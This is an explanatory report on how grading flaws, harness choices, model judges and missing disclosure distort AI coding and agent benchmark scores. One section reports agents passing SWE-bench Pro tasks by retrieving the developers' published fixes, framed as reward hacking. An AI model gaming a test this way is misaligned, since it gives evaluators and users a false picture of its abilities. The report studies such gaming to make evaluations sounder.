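Coding benchmarks can misgrade solutions when their tests demand too much or too little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which was meant to replace SWE-bench Verified with longer and more realistic tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Software agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

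Most of the faults cause false fails. Some tests require details of the code that the instructions don't mention, and some instructions leave out a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete program can pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

The audit doesn't give a corrected score for any model. Adding 30 points to every result would be wrong, because models pass many of the broken tasks. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and if only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% has passed at least a third of the broken ones. The true share of broken tasks could also be higher than 30%, because the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged.

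Tasks that models fail are especially likely to be faulty. To build Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues began with 1,311 tasks on which three leading models had succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. Their human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One task from SWE-bench Pro required particular labels and log messages that the instructions never specified. Another, from a benchmark for translating programs into Rust, accepted only the function signatures in a handwritten reference. In four tasks from a third benchmark, the grader waited for events that the software never triggered, so every attempt timed out.

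That share doesn't apply to ordinary tasks. A fault that rejects every correct answer makes a task look hard, so selecting hard tasks also selects broken ones. The same selection leaves out most tasks with lenient tests, because those look easy. Anthropic similarly advises evaluators to suspect the task when a leading model makes many attempts and fails them all.

### Crashes from the wrong flaw

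CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce known software flaws, passes an agent's input if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed one. An input that triggers a different flaw can also pass, because the fixed version sometimes repairs other flaws besides the target.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, tested how often this happens by regrading the final answers from one complete run of GLM-5.3. Under the ordinary rule, 1,286 of the 1,507 answers (85.3%) passed. Ding and Wu then also required the crash to come from the intended flaw. They concluded that 89 of the accepted inputs had triggered a different flaw, and that the crash reports for another ten gave too little evidence to decide. Rejecting all 99 lowered the score to 78.8%. Accepting the ten unclear cases would make it 79.4%.

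One of the 89 involved HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text. The target flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table, but GLM-5.3's input crashed a different part of the program. The input passed because the fixed version also included an unrelated repair to that part.

The ordinary rule may also fail inputs that should pass. It rejected 149 inputs because they crashed both the vulnerable and the fixed versions, but 20 of these had triggered the intended flaw in the vulnerable version. An incomplete repair could explain why such inputs still crashed the fixed version.

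Ding and Wu also checked whether each task's description, crash report, official repair and program versions concern the same flaw, and found inconsistencies in 338 tasks (22.4%). In the largest group, 205 tasks, the fixed version still contains a flaw that fits the description, so an agent can follow the description and fail. In another 110, the description and the official repair both concern a different flaw from the one in the crash report. In those 110 tasks, 40% of the accepted inputs had triggered the wrong flaw, compared with 3.7% in tasks with no inconsistency. An agent that reproduces the flaw in a mistaken description has arguably done what the instructions asked, so the 78.8% measures something narrower than following instructions.

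The evidence for the inconsistent tasks is stronger than the evidence for the lower score. A language model labelled every task twice, experts settled the 107 disagreements, and a blind human review of 90 other labels changed only two. The verdicts on the regraded answers came almost entirely from the same language model or from automatic matching of crash reports, and no one has independently validated them. The regrade also covers only one run of one model, so it doesn't show whether the stricter rule would change a ranking.

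### When the published solution is within reach

The problems in SWE-bench Pro come from real projects whose developers have already fixed them, so an agent with internet access may be able to pass the tests by copying the fix. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a stricter setup that Cursor, which makes coding software, used to prevent this. It deleted each project's version history before the agent started and blocked the internet except for downloads of software packages.

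| Model | Standard setup | Fixes closed off | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

The experiment reran the agents instead of regrading their earlier work, so random variation also affected the scores, but not nearly enough to explain drops this large. Blocking the internet could also deprive an agent of legitimate help, such as documentation, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point under the same restrictions. This suggests that the restrictions barely lower the score of a model that doesn't look for the published fix.

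Cursor also had a language model read the logs of all 731 Opus 4.8 attempts without seeing which had passed. It classed 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix, or about 55% of all tasks. Since the score fell by only 14 points, Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks without the fix. Copying may also help explain how models pass tasks with overly strict tests, because the original fix matches details that an agent couldn't infer from the instructions.

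Cursor sells Composer 2.5 and promotes its own benchmark, built from private code, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. But the stricter setup lowered its own model's score most, and Opus's lead over Composer grew from 12 to 19 points. Jain notes that how far scores fell depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to find fixes more often when told to work without stopping.

### Partial or full credit

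Even when every individual check is right, the evaluator has to decide how to combine the results. Harness-Bench gives partial credit for each of a task's three to seven parts. On its general tasks, Yao and colleagues report that 50.8% of attempts scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but only 26.2% earned full credit. Counting 0.8 as a success, rather than requiring full credit, would therefore nearly double the success rate for the same attempts.

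The credit rule can also change a ranking. Across all Harness-Bench tasks, Codex had a higher average score than Goose (65.3 against 62.0), but Goose earned full credit more often (26.1% of attempts against 23.8%).

The gap is wider on tasks with more parts. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 administrative tasks in simulated hospital and insurance systems. The tasks have 1,698 subtasks, an average of about 12.6 each, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. GPT-5.4, using OpenAI's own software for operating a computer, passed 82.8% of the subtasks but completed only 26.7% of the tasks.

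If the agent's failures had been spread at random, it would have completed only about 9% of tasks of average length. The actual figure is higher because failures tend to occur together. Claude Opus 4.6, working through Anthropic's equivalent software, passed fewer subtasks than GPT-5.4 but completed more tasks (36.3%). The difference is 13 tasks, which could be due to chance.

Full credit also magnifies the grader's mistakes, because one subtask wrongly marked as failed fails the whole task. Under partial credit, the task would lose credit for only that subtask. GPT-5.4 judged 521 of the subtasks, and a check of 60 verdicts showed 93.3% agreement. At that rate, if every disagreement were an independent error by the judge, nearly a quarter of the tasks would contain at least one wrong verdict.

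For tasks with several components, Anthropic recommends partial credit. A customer-service agent that diagnoses the problem and verifies the customer but can't issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately, yet grading that gives credit only for full completion scores both as failures. But a hospital that submits an insurance claim with one document missing may have to redo the work, so the share of tasks completed in full is more informative there.

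### Replacing one model judge with another

When no test or answer key exists, evaluators often have a language model judge the answers. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. Five models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where one user had voted for the better answer in each pair. The answers came from nine systems, which form 36 pairs of systems, so a random ranking would put about 18 of them in the same order as the voters did.

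| Judge | Agreement with individual votes (κ) | Pairs of systems in the voters' order | Same verdict after swapping the answers' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 of 36 | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 of 36 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 of 36 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 of 36 | 89.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 of 36 | 78.5% |

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect agreement. All five values are low, partly because each pair of answers has only one vote and people's tastes differ. Averaging over many votes reduces that noise, so a judge can disagree with many individual voters and still rank the systems much as the voters do overall. The correlation between the judges' rankings and the voters' ranged from 0.17 for Luna to 0.89 for Haiku and Flash-Lite. The two larger Claude models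 were more consistent than Haiku when the answers swapped places, but they matched the voters less well. The votes record what users preferred, so this doesn't show that the larger models were worse at spotting mistakes.

With only nine systems, the rankings could differ this much by chance. The judges' preferences for particular companies are better evidence of bias. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own developers more than the voters did, Haiku favoured its own developer's systems less, and Luna favoured Anthropic's much more.

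Evaluators without human votes often check a result by asking a second judge from another company. On the 23 pairs of systems where the voters had a clear preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters 22 times. Both were wrong about the same pair, so checking one against the other caught no errors. Luna reached a clear verdict on only 14 pairs and was wrong on half of them. Requiring a second judge to agree with Luna removed most of those errors but left a verdict on only eight pairs. Han and Kim point out that an evaluator without the votes couldn't tell a good pair of judges from a bad one.

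Judges agree much more often when answers are close to simply right or wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded stored answers that GPT-5.4 had already graded, from nine models on 22 sets of cybersecurity questions. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and their rankings of the models had a rank correlation of 0.98. GPT-5.4 scored its own answers only 0.22 points higher than Sonnet did.

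A more lenient judge can raise every score while barely changing the ranking. *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research work, compared pass-or-fail verdicts from a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge. The two agreed 92.8% of the time (κ = 0.72). The published counts imply that Qwen passed 648 items that DeepSeek failed and DeepSeek passed 67 that Qwen failed, so switching from DeepSeek to Qwen would raise the overall pass rate from 82% to 88%. On a smaller set of tasks, the models' ranks changed little, and mostly between neighbours. No people had labelled the items, so the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate.

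At the other extreme, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that model judges' rankings of marketing ideas typically correlated at 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and that changing the judge often reordered the models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that most of its 16 judges changed their verdicts more often on a harder benchmark when the order of the answers was swapped, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often.

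An evaluator can also keep the same judge and change its instructions. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had two open models score the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems under different grading instructions. The rankings under the changed instructions correlated at about 0.95 to 0.96 with those under the original instructions. Each score averaged 64 judgments, which removed most of the judges' randomness, so rankings based on single judgments should be less stable. Two other judges gave nearly every solution close to 10 out of 10, so their scores gave little basis for ranking the solutions under any instructions.

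### Grading by hand

Most of these experiments use human judgments as the reference, but people also disagree, especially on complicated questions. In Hasan and Lwowski's experiment, two people agreed on which option a model had chosen in 38 of 40 replies. Shi and colleagues gave two experts the harder task of labelling why agents had failed in 200 attempts. The experts agreed with each other with a κ of 0.66, and a model judge agreed with the reference labels with a κ of 0.51.

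Hand grading can cover work that has no simple automatic test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded their output against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

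Hand grading may have revealed a difference that automatic graders missed, but the tasks also differed. The index combines standard benchmarks, while the new test uses office and research work, and Claude may be better at that kind of work. To separate the two explanations, Epoch AI would have to grade the same outputs both by hand and automatically. Hand grading on such tasks doesn't always separate the leading models either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 65% in an October round.

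### A gap between two equal models

Grading errors distort a comparison most when they affect one model more than another. Suppose models A and B each solve 700 of 1,000 tasks. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 10% of A's correct answers and 2% of B's, perhaps because A uses a less common answer format. A scores 63.0% and B scores 68.6%, so they appear 5.6 points apart despite solving the same number of tasks. The standard error of that gap is about 2 points even without pairing results by task, so the difference would look statistically significant.

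In general, if a model solves a share p of the tasks, and the grader has a false-fail rate f and a false-pass rate g for that model, the expected score is

score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

If the false-fail rate f and the false-pass rate g are the same for both models, grading errors multiply the expected gap between their scores by 1 − f − g. With f at 10% and g at 5%, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The expected order of the models reverses only if f + g is more than 1.

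Evaluators should therefore estimate the grader's error rates separately for each model. An overall accuracy of 94% on correct answers would hide the difference between A and B. Distinguishing a 10% false-fail rate from a 2% one with 80% power requires about 135 correct answers from each model. Evaluators also have to check some of the answers that the grader accepted, since a sample of rejected answers can't contain a false pass.

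Blinding keeps the people or models who check the answers from favouring one side. The evaluator removes the models' names, mixes their outputs in random order, and hides the automatic grader's verdict. If two answers appear side by side, each should come first half the time. Even with blinding, a model's style can influence the verdict. Han and Kim's judges never saw the systems' names, yet several favoured their own developer's systems.

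All the models also need the same version of the grader, including its code, its instructions and any model that acts as judge. Grading code can change without an announcement. The code for MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, searches the whole reply for an answer, whereas the code for its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only the text after the last "Answer:". Hasan and Lwowski found no mention of the change in either benchmark's paper.

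Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026) leaderboard lists scores from different judges. GPT-5.4 judged the written subtasks for the original results, while Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge for results that Anthropic produced itself. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8, which tied for first at 51.9%. Anthropic used a different harness too, and warns against comparing its results directly with the others. If a grader changes partway through a comparison, the evaluator can regrade every model's saved outputs with the new version.

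## What public leaderboards and benchmark revisions show

Public leaderboards sometimes list one model under two harnesses, so a reader can estimate the harness's effect without running any evaluations. These scores cover many models, including some of the newest. But nobody designed the comparisons as experiments, and two rows that share a model name often differ in several ways besides the harness.

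### Gaps of up to 48 points on one leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts costing about $40,000. Before then, only two of those benchmarks had been used to test four or more of the models with the same agent harness.

The team also wrote a generalist harness, which used the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark, and compared it with harnesses written for particular benchmarks. The specialist harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random 50 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. The team dropped a third comparison, on airline customer service, because the specialist harness had real test examples in its prompt.

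The specialist harness for SWE-bench Verified Mini is SWE-Agent, which gives the model custom commands for editing code. The next table shows some of the paired scores from the leaderboard's page for this benchmark.

| Model | Higher score | Lower score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low reasoning) | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
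| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (high reasoning) | 54% | 46% | 8 |

Chance can't explain the largest gaps. GPT-5 solved 23 tasks with SWE-Agent and 6 with the generalist harness, and the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points even if the two runs were independent. The smallest gap in the table could easily be due to chance, since two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 without high reasoning scored 54% and 68% in the same harness.

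GPT-5's gap is also three times the 11-point maximum Epoch AI found for the model on the full SWE-bench Verified. The most likely reason is the choice of harnesses, since the generalist harness was not built for coding.

On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better with one called SeeAct. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 to run and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, but their scores were about 2 points apart.

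Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic changed both the harness and the grading. The leaderboard helps separate the two effects. Its page on Claude Code lists the model at 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard before any manual correction, so roughly 36 of the 53 points seem to come from the harness and 17 from the grading. The split is approximate because the benchmark has only 45 tasks.

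### Two scores for Claude Opus 4.5

Zhang and colleagues argue for disclosing harnesses, citing Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. The first figure matches Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, run by the benchmark's makers, which gives 45.89% with a margin of 3.6 points.

The second figure is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues credit it to Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents. But Morph's *Claude Models Comparison* (2026) lists 55.4% as an internal result for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model. Quesma (2026) published a chart in April that lists 55.4% for Claude Code with Opus 4.5, but only as a self-reported score with no named source. The 9.5-point gap may therefore compare two different models.

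Better-documented scores for Opus 4.5 are closer together. Joobandi (2026) reports running the model in three commercial harnesses on all 731 public tasks in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*. The Center for AI Safety ran it in Terminus-2, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists that result alongside Anthropic's own.

| Harness | Who ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
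| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's setup | Anthropic | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |

The range is 5.9 points, about three standard errors. Joobandi works for the company that makes Auggie and credits Auggie's lead to an index of the whole codebase. But Auggie leads Claude Code by only 2 points, which chance could explain, and Terminus-2 came within half a point of Auggie without such an index.

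The smaller range also weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' arguments. They point out that six leading models span only 4.9 points under Scale Labs' harness, about half the gap they cite for Opus 4.5 alone. With the documented scores, the gap for Opus 4.5 nearly equals the span of the six models.

### How often the native harness wins

Terminal-Bench lists several models under both Terminus-2 and the developer's own harness. On the main leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, four of five models scored higher with the developer's harness, by 0.2 to 5.2 points. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 73.9% with Terminus-2 and 65.8% with Google's Gemini CLI.

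The same page compares seven models on versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the benchmark. The table shows how many points higher each model scored with its native harness than with Terminus-2.

| Model | Native harness | Lead on 2.0 | Lead on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex | 20.0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 3.9 | 7.0 |
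| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | −4.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | −4.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | −1.7 | −3.6 |

Models usually score higher with their native harnesses, but the advantage is large only for OpenAI's models. Buchanan and colleagues' experiment with longer time limits suggests that most of GPT-5.4's advantage comes from Codex being faster. The smaller advantages are uncertain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with Terminus-2 on version 2.1, Snorkel AI gives a score of 65.6% on the leaderboard and 70.7% in the comparison, and which harness scores higher depends on which figure is used.

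Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests understanding of codebases, GPT-5.4 scored 4.5 points higher in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that works through shell commands. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Pro, CAIS found that GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, GPT-5.4 mini 12 points higher and GPT-5.4 nano 15 points higher.

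### What repairing 28 tasks did to the scores

Changing the tasks can also change which harness looks better. Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 in May with changes to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine of the 28 relied on outside software or websites that had changed since the team built the benchmark. Eight allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests. One asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

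Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, rising 12.1 points from 58.0% to 70.1%. Its success rate on the repaired tasks rose by about 38 points if its results on the other 61 stayed the same. With Terminus-2, the same model gained only 0.9 points.

The seven models gained an average of 7.1 points with native harnesses and 2.5 with Terminus-2. Either the repairs removed obstacles that had mostly affected the native harnesses, or Terminus-2 had other problems that the repairs didn't fix. If the later runs used newer versions of the native harnesses, part of the native-harness gain would come from those updates.

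The revision also reversed the ranking of two companies' products, without either company releasing a new model. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI by 3.3 points on version 2.0 but led by 3.0 on version 2.1. Both leads are small enough to be luck.

Scores from different versions of a benchmark are not comparable, and it can be hard to tell which version a score comes from. According to Morph (2026), Scale replaced the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro with a checked set of 642 in September 2026. Anyone who downloads the benchmark without specifying a version now gets the new set under the old name.

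### Leaderboards in late 2026

Some newer leaderboards name the harness in every row. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* ranks pairs of agents and models instead of models alone. MBABench 2.0, which asks agents to build financial models in spreadsheets, lists OpenAI's Astra under two harnesses. In Codex, Astra passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks, twice the 7.9% that Claude Fable 5.1 passed in Claude Code. In ChatGPT, Astra also passed 7.9%.

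Astra solved 8 tasks in ChatGPT and 16 in the other setting. If all 8 are among the 16, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.008, which is strong evidence of a difference. If Astra solved 4 of the 8 only in ChatGPT, the p-value is 0.08. The published percentages don't show how many tasks Astra solved in both settings.

Published Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for two current Claude models conflict. Snorkel AI's summary of the leaderboard lists Opus 5.5 at 64.8% and Sonnet 5.5 at 61.8%. Anthropic's figures, as collected by Morph, are 66.4% for Opus and 70.6% for Sonnet. The standard error for Opus is about 2.6 points, so neither source establishes which model is better.

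### What published scores can't separate

Two leaderboards can rank the same two models in opposite orders even when each uses one harness for both. On SWE-bench Pro, Scale Labs uses mini-SWE-agent, and GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 59.1% to 51.9%. CAIS uses Terminus-2, and Claude leads by 56.7% to 50.5%. The gap between the models shifts by 13 points from one leaderboard to the other, far more than chance would produce on 731 tasks.

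The harnesses may not be the only cause of the difference in scores, because the evaluators also set different limits. Scale Labs allowed 250 turns, while CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task, and GPT-5.4 has run out of time with Terminus-2 before. CAIS also hid each project's version history and blocked GitHub so that agents couldn't copy the published fix. A reader can't tell how much each of these differences contributed.

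Leaderboard scores from different dates may have been produced under different rules. When Scale released SWE-bench Pro in 2025, GPT-5 had the top score of 23.3%. The leaderboard now lists GPT-5, with high reasoning, at 41.8%. Scale Labs ran some entries with a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, and others with no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns, which may explain much of the increase. The rise in the best score from 23.3% to 80.3%, which took eight months according to OpenAI's audit, therefore overstates how much models improved, since the increase in GPT-5's own score equals about a third of it.

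Evaluators also put unequal effort into different models. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 41.0% when Scale Labs tested it with SWE-Agent, but its developer reported 56.4%, according to Morph. When Joobandi ran the model in Codex, its native harness, it scored 46.5%. Most of the 15-point gap must therefore come from something other than the harness, such as the reasoning setting, the test environment or the developer's experience with its own model.

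Comparisons also depend on which results are selected. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared a new coding model from their company, Cognition, with its rivals on SWE-bench Pro. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses and reported the best result for each, but ran their own model in only one. For GPT-5.3-Codex, they used OpenAI's reported score, although their own best result across three harnesses was 54.0%, compared with the 56.8% on Quesma's chart.

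These choices favoured the rivals. If the three harnesses were equally good, picking the best score would add about 1 point by luck, assuming the same variation between runs as on SWE-bench Verified. Baronio and colleagues disclosed their choices, but a company that tries several setups and publishes only the best score gains the same advantage without disclosing it. Companies also choose whether to publish at all. Auggie came first in its maker's test, and a company whose product came last would have little reason to publish the result.

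Even the number of tasks can differ between runs of the same benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of problems with its infrastructure. An agent that solves 70% of those 477 tasks would score about 67% on the full 500 if the missing 23 counted as failures.

### Where the largest gaps come from

Published gaps between harnesses are similar to those in controlled grids when every harness suits the task reasonably well. The documented scores for Opus 4.5 span 6 points, and the gaps on SWE Atlas are 3 to 5 points. In Harness-Bench, nine of the ten models varied by 5 to 10 points across seven harnesses.

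A team at the research institute imec also found small gaps between harnesses in a September 2026 test described by Morph. The team ran two open models in Claude Code, Codex and PI on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Qwen3.8-27B solved between 28 and 33 tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32 or 33. For GLM, Codex used half as much computing time as the other two, so the choice of harness affected computing time more than accuracy.

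The largest gaps occur when a model can't work properly in one of the harnesses, as with Qwen3.8-27B in Goose and GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus-2.

Something similar probably happened with the generalist harness on SWE-bench Verified Mini. A harness that was merely less helpful probably wouldn't take o3 from 46% to zero. The gaps were also larger for OpenAI's models (34 to 48 points) than for the Claude models (8 to 34), which suggests that OpenAI's models had particular difficulty with that harness.

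Kapoor and colleagues didn't analyse the logs from that benchmark in detail, so the cause is uncertain. On three other benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. In one of these, AssistantBench, the benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the agent couldn't find it, but the harness's instructions were to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then wrote an explanation in the answer field, which the grader counted as wrong.

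A 40-point gap of this kind is good evidence that a model and a harness are incompatible, but developers can't reliably use it to estimate the gain from switching between two harnesses that both suit the model.

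## Reporting results so that comparisons are fair

To interpret a gap between two models' scores, a reader needs to know the harness, the limits, the number of runs and the grader. Published results seldom include all of these. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, they checked for the minimum information needed to repeat the test. This was the temperature and maximum output length, plus the harness, evaluation plan and run limits for agents. At least one item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations, and no agent result included an evaluation plan or run limits.

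For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported, outside evaluators disclosed 16.6% of the basic details on average and developers disclosed none. These figures cover only what reached the database, mostly through automatic converters and copies of leaderboards, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in a long document may count as missing.

Readers can rarely check one source against another, because 98.2% of the pairs were each reported by only one organisation. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for.

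Error bars are also uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that presented benchmarks and found that statistical testing was rare. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored how fully well-known benchmark papers describe their own evaluations. Eight agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four papers on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the harness. Only the agent papers were scored on the harness, but this doesn't explain the gap, because their average without that item is 0.36. One person did all the scoring. The papers are the ones that introduced each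 benchmark, so newer reports of results may disclose more. None of these audits counted error bars or repeated runs in results from 2025 or 2026.

### One harness, each model's own, or every combination

The simplest way to compare two models is to run both in the same harness. Anyone can repeat the test if the harness is public, and the evaluator can't favour one model by giving it a better harness. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models because customizing the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. Zhang and colleagues also accept locked harnesses as valid, but point out that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, for example, changed by 38 points between two harnesses. A locked harness is the right choice for a team that already has its own software and wants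 to know which model to put in it.

A customer who buys Codex or Claude Code gets a model and a harness together, so testing the model in a third harness doesn't measure the product they bought. Epoch AI also considers testing leading products necessary for assessing the frontier of what AI can do. However, comparing products in their native harnesses doesn't show why one scored higher. Its developer may have a better model, or may have spent longer on the harness or tuned it on the benchmark's public tasks. The report should give each product's version and the test dates, because a harness update can change the product while the model's name stays the same.

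Some evaluators search for the best harness for each model instead of using the one its developer chose. This can correct for a poor choice by the developer, but the search favours whichever model gets more attempts, and the highest score is partly due to luck.

A grid, which runs every model in every harness, can show whether a ranking holds when the harness changes. It can also show how much of a gain comes from the model, which a researcher needs to know before crediting an improvement to better training. The main objection is that a grid takes many more runs, since five models in four harnesses need 20 sets instead of five. Some native harnesses also work only with their developer's models, which leaves some cells of the grid empty. The results also depend on which harnesses the evaluator includes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard measure of how different two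 harnesses are, so an evaluator can make the harness look more important just by adding a very bare one.

### Equal budgets and equal effort

Even after the evaluator has chosen the harnesses, a "fair" comparison can mean giving both models the same budget or the same amount of tuning.

Agents given an equal budget in one unit, such as steps, usually have unequal budgets in others, such as running time. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, every agent had at most 50 steps per task. The table shows what each model used across all three harnesses, with running time summed as if the tasks had run one after another.

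| Model | Tokens | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.5 million | $79 | 8 hours |
| GLM-5.1 | 70.7 million | $48 | 25 hours |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.8 million | $89 | 51 hours |

Kimi used almost four times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and took more than six times as long, but cost only 12% more. A tight token limit would have held Kimi back far more than GPT-5.4, while a spending limit would have affected the two almost equally. The evaluator should limit whichever resource the intended user is short of, and publish how much of the others each model used.

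Equal effort means trying the same number of prompts, or spending the same number of hours, on each model. It suits a comparison of what models can do once someone has learned to use them. The evaluator has to do this tuning on tasks separate from the final test. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test. On a 500-task benchmark, that leaves 100 to 150 tasks for the final test, which roughly doubles the standard error compared with testing on all 500. The network adds that the size of the tuning set matters more than its percentage, so a large benchmark can keep a larger share of its tasks for the test.

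Equal effort during an evaluation doesn't remove the advantage a model has from earlier tuning. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that the software company LangChain had tuned for one model. The harness scored lower with another model, and trying ten new prompts with each would not have removed the first model's advantage. Equal trials and equal spending can also conflict, because ten trials cost more with an expensive model than with a cheap one.

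A test for dangerous capability may need to set both standards aside. Its purpose is to find out whether a model crosses a threshold, and an attacker won't limit their effort to keep comparisons between models fair. The UK AI Security Institute cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If one model needs 40 prompt variants before it completes a dangerous task and another needs five, stopping at five for both would miss the first model's capability.

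The best setup is relevant only to attackers who could build and run it. The institute's protocol considers how much skill, specialist knowledge and computing power different kinds of attackers have. A setup that needs a team of engineers is relevant to a state-backed group but shows little about what an amateur could do. The evaluator should also rerun the best setup on fresh tasks, to remove the part of its score that came from luck, and report how many setups failed. A low score after two days of tuning is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score after two months.

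### A description of the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent result come with a Harness Card, which describes the harness in seven layers. The table summarizes the layers and shows how they apply to the full harness from their experiment.

| Layer | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
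| Tools | Tool list, descriptions, error messages | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, errors in a fixed format |
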